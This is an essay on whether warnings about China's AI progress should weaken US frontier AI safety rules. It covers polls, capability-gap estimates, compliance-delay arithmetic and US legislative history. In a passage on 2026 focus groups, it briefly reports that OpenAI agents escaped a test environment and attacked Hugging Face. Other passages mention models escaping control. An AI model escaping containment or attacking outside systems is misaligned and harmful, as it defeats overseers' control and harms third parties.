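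Americans could check a warning about Japan more easily, because they could buy Japanese memory chips. In the late 1970s the Japanese government organized joint research among the country's largest chipmakers, and by the early 1980s those firms were taking sales from American ones. US companies argued that antitrust law deterred them from doing the same kind of joint research. If a court found that a joint project had illegally restricted competition, the companies could owe three times the damage they had caused.

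Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which passed the House 417–0 and the Senate 97–0. The act required courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. Companies that notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing an agreement owed only actual damages if they later lost a case. Price fixing remained illegal. In 1993 Congress extended these rules to joint production.

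Japanese competition was real, but that didn't mean antitrust law was holding American firms back. The Justice Department had seldom sued over joint research, so the act mostly removed a fear of lawsuits. In return, legislators required companies to disclose their ventures to receive the protection. A frontier developer that cites China when asking for relief from a safety rule could likewise be required to disclose its test results.

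In 2017, Sam Altman described to US intelligence officials a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that no customer or voter could have observed. Some public evidence supported his story. China's State Council published a plan that year to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. But the plan was a public industrial strategy, not a secret crash program.

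His listeners' job was to find out about secret foreign programs, so they were unusually well placed to check the story, and one of them later dismissed it. If that official's judgment was typical, the episode suggests that such warnings work best on people who cannot investigate them, including most legislators and nearly all voters.

### What survey experiments have tested

To measure how well the China argument works, researchers would have to ask a random half of a sample about a safety rule, and ask the other half the same question after warning them that the rule would help China. No experiment described here does this, but several come close enough to be informative.

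America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) asked the same people the same question twice. The pollsters interviewed 2,000 registered voters online in May 2024, in partnership with Gingrich360, a company associated with the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich. They first asked whether people preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that would limit its development. They then told respondents that if American development slowed, China and its ruling Communist Party could take the world lead in AI, and asked whether that or rapid development at home was the greater risk to Americans' safety. China's leadership worried 43%, while 36% chose rapid development at home. After a question about whether they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI (74% did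 not), respondents saw the original question again:

| Preferred policy | Before the China questions | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Develop as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Put limits on development | 66% | 50% |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% |

Support for speed rose by 14 percentage points. In its summary of the results, the sponsor advises readers that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions" on AI.

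America's New Majority Project notes that rapid development remained the minority position. The poll had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the warning. Some respondents may have guessed what the pollsters wanted when the question was repeated, and no respondent heard a rebuttal to the warning.

In its 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, GovAI randomly assigned the messages that respondents read. Some read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official. Others read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking. The message about staying ahead did little to change opinions. Only the warning that quoted Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the country should invest more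 in military AI by 27%.

That result does not show that the China argument is weak. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race, so the message about staying ahead may have added little. GovAI also asked about military spending and cooperation with China, not about whether people would give up a safety rule.

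For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff ran a field experiment with an AI think tank, emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and a story raised it by 34%, compared with emails about the think tank itself. Economic and ethical framings engaged the offices equally, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that this was true regardless of party. A legislator whose office engages with an email about competitiveness may still vote for a safety rule, and an economic framing need not mention China.

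One experiment did vary whether people thought about the foreign rival, but it took place in China. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes how researchers reminded some Chinese internet users of competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They then measured how willing people were to share personal data with companies and with government, and found that the reminders increased willingness. The result suggests that thinking about a rival can weaken people's desire for protection, and that this is not peculiar to Americans, although giving up some of one's own privacy is different from giving up a rule that protects everyone.

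### What the polls and the 2026 election can show

When polls ask Americans to choose between AI safety and the American lead in AI, majorities tend to choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if these might cede the lead to China, and more Republicans favored regulation on those terms than opposed it. A survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025 had a similar result when respondents were told that American companies would become less competitive globally. Most voters in that survey also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China down.

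These voters had heard a version of the warning and still chose the rules, which suggests that mentioning China is not enough to defeat regulation. But the survey had no comparison group that heard nothing about China, so support might have been much higher without the warning. A survey question about the United States hypothetically losing its lead may also frighten people less than an official announcing that China has just overtaken it.

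Concern about China does not seem to fade as people learn about AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, in which 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale that went up to 10. People who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from broader views of China. If so, better public information about AI would do little to weaken warnings about China.

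Answers also change with the alternatives on offer. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which promotes AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, using volunteers from online panels. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. It was highest when voters chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, with users responsible for illegal activity under the second option. Voters who reject that option have not necessarily rejected the argument about China. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centers without AI rules to data centers with them.

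Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 to test messages in favor of safety rules. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They had taken the warning about China as a reason for rules that cover both countries. Conservatives were unmoved when the script cited AI executives' warnings of catastrophe. They became more receptive in the second round, after hearing how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The groups were too small to represent conservatives in general, and the second script also differed from the first in other ways.

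The November 2026 exit polls show that AI mattered to voters, but they provide little information about China. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, a voter who fears losing control of advanced AI would give the same answer as one who dislikes a nearby data center's noise and electricity use. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good and that large majorities opposed a data center in their own community. Most Republicans opposed one too, but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

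In the midterm election, voters passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centers. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of these were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning requirements. Voters most often named the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy, according to CBS News (2026). Trump had spent the autumn warning that regulation would help China, and his party lost, but voters had so many other concerns that the result doesn't show whether they rejected his warning.

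Officials, not voters, usually grant these concessions. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was "an open secret in DC" that any proposal can succeed if its backers link it to China. If she is right, a warning about China could persuade officials to relax a safety rule even when most of the public prefers to keep it.

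## Four claims inside the argument, and the evidence for each

An official who hears that a safety rule will hand victory to China can test the warning by separating the claims it depends on:

- China is close behind.
- The rule would cost enough time to matter.
- The country that leads gains a lasting advantage.
- China will not restrain itself.

If any of the four claims is false, keeping the rule causes little or none of the loss the speaker predicts. Each claim can sound plausible while the whole argument is unlikely. If the claims were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. That might still persuade a legislator who thinks losing to China would be nine times as bad as losing the rule.

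Evidence that China can catch up fast supports one of the four claims but weakens another, that being ahead brings a permanent advantage. China is close behind partly because AI techniques spread quickly, which also makes a lead less likely to last.

### How close China is

People who think China has nearly caught up can point to Kimi K3, a model the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that it outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and trailed only those companies' most recent models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag was out of date. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*,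 Kimi K3 was also the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, and David Sacks responded that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much larger gap in cyberattack skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. A model can therefore be excellent at ordinary programming and still be well behind at cyberattacks.

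To express a gap in months, researchers usually look for the date when an American company released a model as capable as the Chinese one, and count forward to the Chinese release. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, with a method that examiners use to score students. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

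1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fits these numbers to the results of many tests and converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that the DeepSeek model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

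The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and tracks the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI separately compares American and Chinese models, both closed and open-weight. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The most recent estimate is in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 27, 2026).

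| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, on a general index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, on the same index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
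| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber tasks only | About 4 months |
| NDTV, reporting AISI | Open-weight and closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Ahmed, reporting Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for those. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described excitement in Silicon Valley over a model that could match Opus 4.8. Two weeks later, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on its private programming test. *How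 far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds the same pattern across many tests, and estimates that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that faulty hosting by outside companies can make Chinese models look worse than they are. CAISI avoided that problem by running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' scores.

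Gaps in percent are harder to interpret than gaps in months, because an average that includes many easy tests will make any two good models look close. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. In CAISI's study, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one mathematics contest, but they scored 46% and 79% on a test of abstract reasoning.

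The margins of error are also wide. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and the top is level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released the same week. If the same errors affect both countries' models, the gap between them is less uncertain than this range suggests.

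Nearly all of these figures fall between four and eight months, so people who say that China is close are right. But the estimates don't show that it is about to overtake the United States, and it isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's figures show it narrowing. CAISI's May report showed it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that Artificial Analysis finds a roughly constant gap. Ahmed expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months because of American chip export limits and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

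Distillation also affects what would happen if American developers slowed down. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese companies would have less to copy if American ones released new models more slowly, and the gap would shrink by less than the delay. The committee chairmen use the report to argue for tougher measures against China, so they had reason to stress copying, but they also describe the Chinese models as cheap and near the frontier.

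A seven-month lag describes how long Chinese models took to match earlier American ones. Reaching today's American level may take China longer, even if everyone else stood still, because the next step may be harder than the last or may need chips that Chinese companies cannot buy. The comparisons also use only released models, so they understate the lead of a developer that keeps a stronger model for its own researchers.

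### How much time a safety rule costs

A rule that makes developers wait for official approval can cause long delays. In 2023, Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for roughly six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. A similar delay in the United States would use up most of its lead over China. Even rules without a waiting period take staff time, and a small company has fewer people to do the paperwork.

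Official estimates of compliance costs mostly concern AI systems other than frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs equal about 5% to 9% of the price of a €170,000 system. A frontier developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model, so paperwork would be a much smaller share of its costs and delay would be a greater concern. California's frontier law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, issue a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents, but it does not make them wait for a regulator's approval. Public estimates of how long such a law delays a release are hard to find.

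In their absence, an official can at least work out what would have to be true for a rule to cost the country its lead. Suppose that American developers are 30 weeks ahead, or about seven months, and that a rule requires three weeks of extra testing before each of four major releases a year. Two more quantities matter:

- *f* is the share of each delay that also holds up work on the next model. It is 1 if the whole company stops while the testers work, and 0 if everyone else carries on.
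- *r* is the share of the lost time that the rival loses too, for example because it has less to copy.

The lead then shrinks each year by 4 × 3 × *f* × (1 − *r*) weeks:

| *f* | *r* | Weeks of lead lost per year | Time until a 30-week lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 years |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 10 years |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

In the last row, every release still comes three weeks late, but the delays don't accumulate, so the lead in released models falls to 27 weeks and stays there. If the lead is only four months, as on cyber tasks, the first row's 2.5 years becomes less than a year and a half. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why people can honestly disagree about a three-week delay when some assume that engineers wait for permission and others assume that they work on the next model while a separate team does the testing.

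Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that people who would give up safety rules for speed wrongly assume that a lead will last, that rules cause long enough delays to matter, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. He argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation because companies know what to expect.

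Some of his evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He reports that British financial firms got approval 40% faster through a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme for testing products under supervision, and that those completing it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But regulators chose which firms could take part, and those firms may already have been better. He also cites a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and later made further reforms. This shows that better-funded regulators can work faster, but 9.9 months is still longer than almost every estimate of the American lead.

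He cites Baidu's six-month delay to show that China is not a lawless competitor, then writes that most leading Chinese models cleared the process "within weeks" once regulators had standardized the paperwork. These claims can both be true if the process was slow at first and became quicker. However, the sources he cites for the faster pace mostly give the number of approvals, such as 346 registered services by March 2025, which does not show how long each company waited.

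Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. His more modest conclusion, that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one, fits the evidence better than the claim that regulation need not be a burden. A speaker who argues that the delay from "regulation" will hand victory to China needs to name a specific rule and the delay it would cause.

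### Whether a lead lasts

The case for a lasting advantage depends mostly on the possibility that AI may soon speed up AI research. If AI systems can do researchers' work, the leading developer can use its best system to build a better one, which then speeds up the work again. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow down. At ten times the present pace, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's speed.

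A country with that advantage might be able to find and destroy a rival's missile submarines, or build an impenetrable missile defense. Leopold Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's superiority over Iraq in 1991. Copying the technology a few months later would not help the rival much if the leader had already done something the rival could not undo.

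Companies also cite more ordinary advantages. The leader attracts money for data centers that others cannot afford, American export controls deny China the best chips, and businesses that have built their software around one model are reluctant to switch.

Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast for any of this to last. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported that the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one on a popular leaderboard fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a general-knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The price of using a model with a given level of performance fell from $20 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text) to $0.07 in about two years. Abiri attributes the convergence to open publication, leaked models, security breaches and researchers who change employers. In 2022, 47%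 of top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China.

This evidence supports a narrower claim than Abiri's. Individual capabilities do spread quickly, and Chinese developers can probably match today's American models within a year. But according to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The leaders lose each advantage within months but replace it with a new one, so their lead has lasted much longer than any single advantage. The gap on the general-knowledge test nearly disappeared, but this is weak evidence that Chinese models caught up, because the best models were approaching full marks.

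Abiri uses DeepSeek's 2025 model to argue that clever engineering can overcome a shortage of chips. The model matched an American one after about $6 million of training, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though he notes that the full cost of development was probably much higher. American companies can use the same techniques with more chips. If Ahmed is right that the chip limits are now widening the gap, the limits have worked better than Abiri expected.

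If leads are short, as Abiri's evidence suggests, a Chinese lead should be short too, provided that the United States could copy China as easily as China has copied the United States. There would then be less reason to fear falling behind for a few months. The United States could copy China at present, because the leading Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, but they might stop doing so if they were ahead.

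None of this rules out a sudden acceleration, since figures from 2024 cannot show what will happen once AI systems do most of the research. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether it will come and whether it would defeat a nuclear deterrent. New inventions would also have to get through procurement and production. If the acceleration did come, there would be less time to check each system, so a lead of a few months would be worth most when safety rules had the most harm to prevent.

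The remaining assumption Abiri identifies is that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. Even a country that kept its lead could be worse off if its own models escaped control or its adversaries obtained the dangerous abilities it had developed. Abiri concludes that unregulated racing weakens security in every period he considers, from cyberattacks and disinformation now to biological weapons and uncontrolled AI later. That conclusion is too sweeping, because the United States would benefit if getting a model earlier let it find flaws in American software before Chinese hackers did. Whether that benefit outweighs the danger depends on what the developer gave up to get the model early, so each safety rule has to be judged separately.

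### Whether China restrains itself

The Chinese government has given Americans reasons to doubt that it will show restraint on AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. In 2023 Chinese regulators drafted rules for generative AI that included a general requirement for companies to obtain a license in advance, then dropped that requirement from the final version. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

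China had binding national rules on generative AI before the United States had any. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public there have had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values". These rules had been in force for well over a year when Sacks argued in 2025 that President Biden's AI order had hamstrung American companies and that China would obviously not do the same.

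These rules mainly restrict what Chinese developers' chatbots tell the public, which is not the kind of restraint Americans worry about. They do not apply to a model that a company trains and keeps for its own use, so a Chinese laboratory could build a dangerous system internally without breaking them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses frontier risks more directly. Its 2025 version warned that people could lose control of advanced AI and that criminals could use AI to help make weapons of mass destruction, and a third version followed in September 2026. But the framework is guidance for companies and for the officials who write technical standards, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

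Chinese laboratories' precautions are uneven. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed an international set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the model refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks step by step. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Z.ai itself published no safety test results for the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so even a careful Chinese developer gives up much of its control when it releases one.

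The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim. China strictly controls some uses of AI but does not yet do much to limit frontier dangers. This evidence does not show what China would do if the United States also accepted limits. A government that refuses to hold back alone may still accept an agreement that binds both sides, and so may American officials who oppose a national rule because China has no equivalent.

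The argument also depends heavily on whether China is trying to build general AI as fast as possible. Rendall and colleagues think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". China's main policy for spreading AI, the AI Plus plan of August 2025, focuses on using existing AI in industry, science and public services. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. When Xi discussed AI with the party's leadership in April 2025, he called for a strong focus on applications.

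Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the plan. DeepSeek's founder has long described general AI as the company's goal, and in 2025 the head of Alibaba said his company was working toward superintelligence. Chinese officials could also be supporting a secret program. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and changes to its rules, because its deliberations are closed.

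A small gap in capability does not prove that there is a race. A company can stay six months behind the leaders by copying them and selling a cheaper product, with no plan to build superintelligence first. Stronger evidence of a race would be a large state-funded project devoted to general AI, or a shift of scarce chips from commercial services to a few very large training runs.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

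If China is not racing yet, American warnings might give it a reason to begin. American politicians announce that they are in a race for dominance and remove safety rules to win it. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants an advantage it could use against them, and spend more on frontier AI. American politicians then cite the Chinese spending as proof that they were right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe.

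Rendall and colleagues give examples of what Chinese leaders have heard from the United States. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire general AI, and Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that such fears are especially hard to calm with AI because, unlike missiles, it cannot be counted. Satellite photographs disproved the missile gap, but a photograph of a data center cannot show how capable the model inside it is, so each government can more easily imagine the worst.

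The argument depends on Chinese leaders responding to what Americans say, which is difficult to separate from their response to what Americans do. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, which would have given Beijing a reason to build up its own industry even if no American politician had mentioned a race. China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 predates those restrictions. American rhetoric could have more effect on priorities within the Chinese program, for example by weakening officials who would rather focus on applications than superintelligence, but Chinese officials' discussions are secret.

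Saying nothing also has a downside if China is in fact racing. American officials can reduce the risk of provoking a race without hiding evidence. CAISI published its methods and margins of error along with its finding that a Chinese model was eight months behind, so readers in Beijing could check most of it. They cannot check a claim that the winner will take everything, and such a claim gives them a stronger reason to speed up.

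## Developers and legislators: the record in the United States

Developers and their investors have been warning American legislators about China since at least 2018. The warning has hardly changed, but legislators have sometimes given them what they wanted and sometimes refused. Legislators were always under other pressures too. Companies complained about the cost of complying with many different state laws, states defended their right to make those laws, parents wanted protection for their children, and donors spent heavily on elections. The best evidence of how much the China argument mattered comes from cases in which legislators heard the same warning but decided differently.

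### Zuckerberg and face recognition

Mark Zuckerberg made his 2018 remark about Chinese competitors in reply to a friendly question. Senators had called him to testify because a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. According to CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, said such controversies always created a danger that Congress would "over-regulate", and asked which legal changes would help and which would not.

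Zuckerberg suggested that Congress could require companies to explain simply how they use people's data and to give users complete control over what they share. He then said the law should leave room for innovation in face recognition. In VentureBeat's fuller quotation, he accepted that companies should obtain "special consent" for it, but said that American companies would fall behind if they could not innovate.

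He asked Congress not to require much more than consent, and it did not. But the senators were not considering a bill on face recognition, so his warning could not have changed a vote. Congress had also failed to pass a general privacy law for years before he spoke. The main later attempts, in 2022 and 2024, ran into disputes over whether to override state privacy laws and whether individuals could sue. Illinois already required companies to get consent before collecting face data. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law, and in 2021 it shut down its face recognition system.

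The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says companies have used the same argument against antitrust and privacy rules. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, answered proposals to break up large technology companies by saying that China would not break up its own.

### California's SB 1047 and the law that followed

In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would also have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

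The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their Assembly members about the bill SB 1047. The site carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. OpenAI also opposed the bill, mainly because it wanted the federal government, not the states, to regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made many of them, it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, publicly supported the bill. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all faced the same Chinese competitors, so that competition alone cannot explain why they disagreed.

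Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, as Andreessen Horowitz had hoped. His veto message does not mention China. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether their use was risky, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He may have had other reasons. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed the bill, and technology companies are a large part of the state's economy. Fear that they would move to Texas might have led him to veto it even if China had no AI industry.

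A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier law now in force. DeepSeek had since released R1, a model that alarmed many American officials, so fear of China was probably stronger than when he vetoed SB 1047. But SB 53 was a lighter bill. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require outside audits, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom seems to have cared more about the burden on developers than about how close China was, though warnings about China may have helped persuade legislators to write a lighter bill.

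### OpenAI asks for relief from state laws

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful models. In its proposals for the AI Action Plan, sent to the White House on March 13, 2025, OpenAI instead favored a voluntary arrangement and described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030" (OpenAI, 2025).

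OpenAI listed four strategic advantages that it thought China had. Two were the Chinese government's power to direct money, energy and talent, and its influence over countries where it finances infrastructure. The other two came from rules in democratic countries, namely American state laws on AI and limits on training AI on copyrighted material. OpenAI reasoned that American states can enforce their laws more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones, so compliance could weaken American developers and benefit China.

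OpenAI asked for relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills introduced in the states that year. Under its proposal, companies that chose to work with the federal government, for example by giving it information about their models, would be protected from liability and from state rules on "frontier model security". OpenAI cited SB 1047 as an example of such a rule, though Newsom had vetoed it more than five months earlier. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that preemption would require an act of Congress.

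The point about enforcement is fair, but OpenAI did not estimate how long any state law would delay its own models. The number of bills is a poor substitute for such an estimate, because most never pass. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in all of 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Many of those laws cover topics such as deepfakes, which have little to do with training a frontier model.

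Google also asked for preemption. TechTarget quotes the company's complaint about "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", and Just Security lists preemption among the main themes the submissions shared.

The companies got some of what they wanted. The Action Plan, published in July 2025, discouraged state regulation of AI and called for removing regulatory barriers, though it could not cancel any state law. In an October letter, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan's recognition that AI is critical to the national interest.

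OpenAI probably did not have to change the administration's mind. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, seven weeks before OpenAI wrote. The company opened its submission by quoting Trump's order on sustaining America's "global dominance", so it was at least partly repeating an argument the president had already accepted.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill by a single vote. Republicans had put a moratorium in it that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. The vote is therefore weak evidence that a majority of the House had accepted any argument for the moratorium.

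Two weeks earlier, senators had questioned Altman at a hearing on AI competitiveness. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who later led the Senate fight for the moratorium, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that "we want to win against China". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites these remarks as evidence that both parties accept the idea of a race.

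Cruz and Cantwell nonetheless took opposite sides on the moratorium. Cantwell joined Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, in sponsoring the amendment to remove it. Blackburn had negotiated a compromise with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and artists, but abandoned it because she considered the exemptions too weak. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected that Congress was taking away their states' powers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency law, though he worries about China at least as much as most supporters of the moratorium do.

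On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it too after Blackburn abandoned the compromise. The moratorium's supporters lost over child safety and states' rights, though almost nobody in the Senate disputed the need to beat China. In September, Cruz was still saying that the country had to put beating China ahead of efforts to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

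### Executive Order 14365 and pressure on the states

In early December 2025, congressional leaders decided against adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, declaring that the United States was in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money left over from a federal broadband program.

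Trump could not repeal state laws this way. Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, wrote four days later that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The Federal Trade Commission has since proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act wherever they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law either.

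Even without that power, the administration could make state laws harder to pass and defend. Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a weaker one in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original and before any court had ruled. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it, so the lawsuits may have sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

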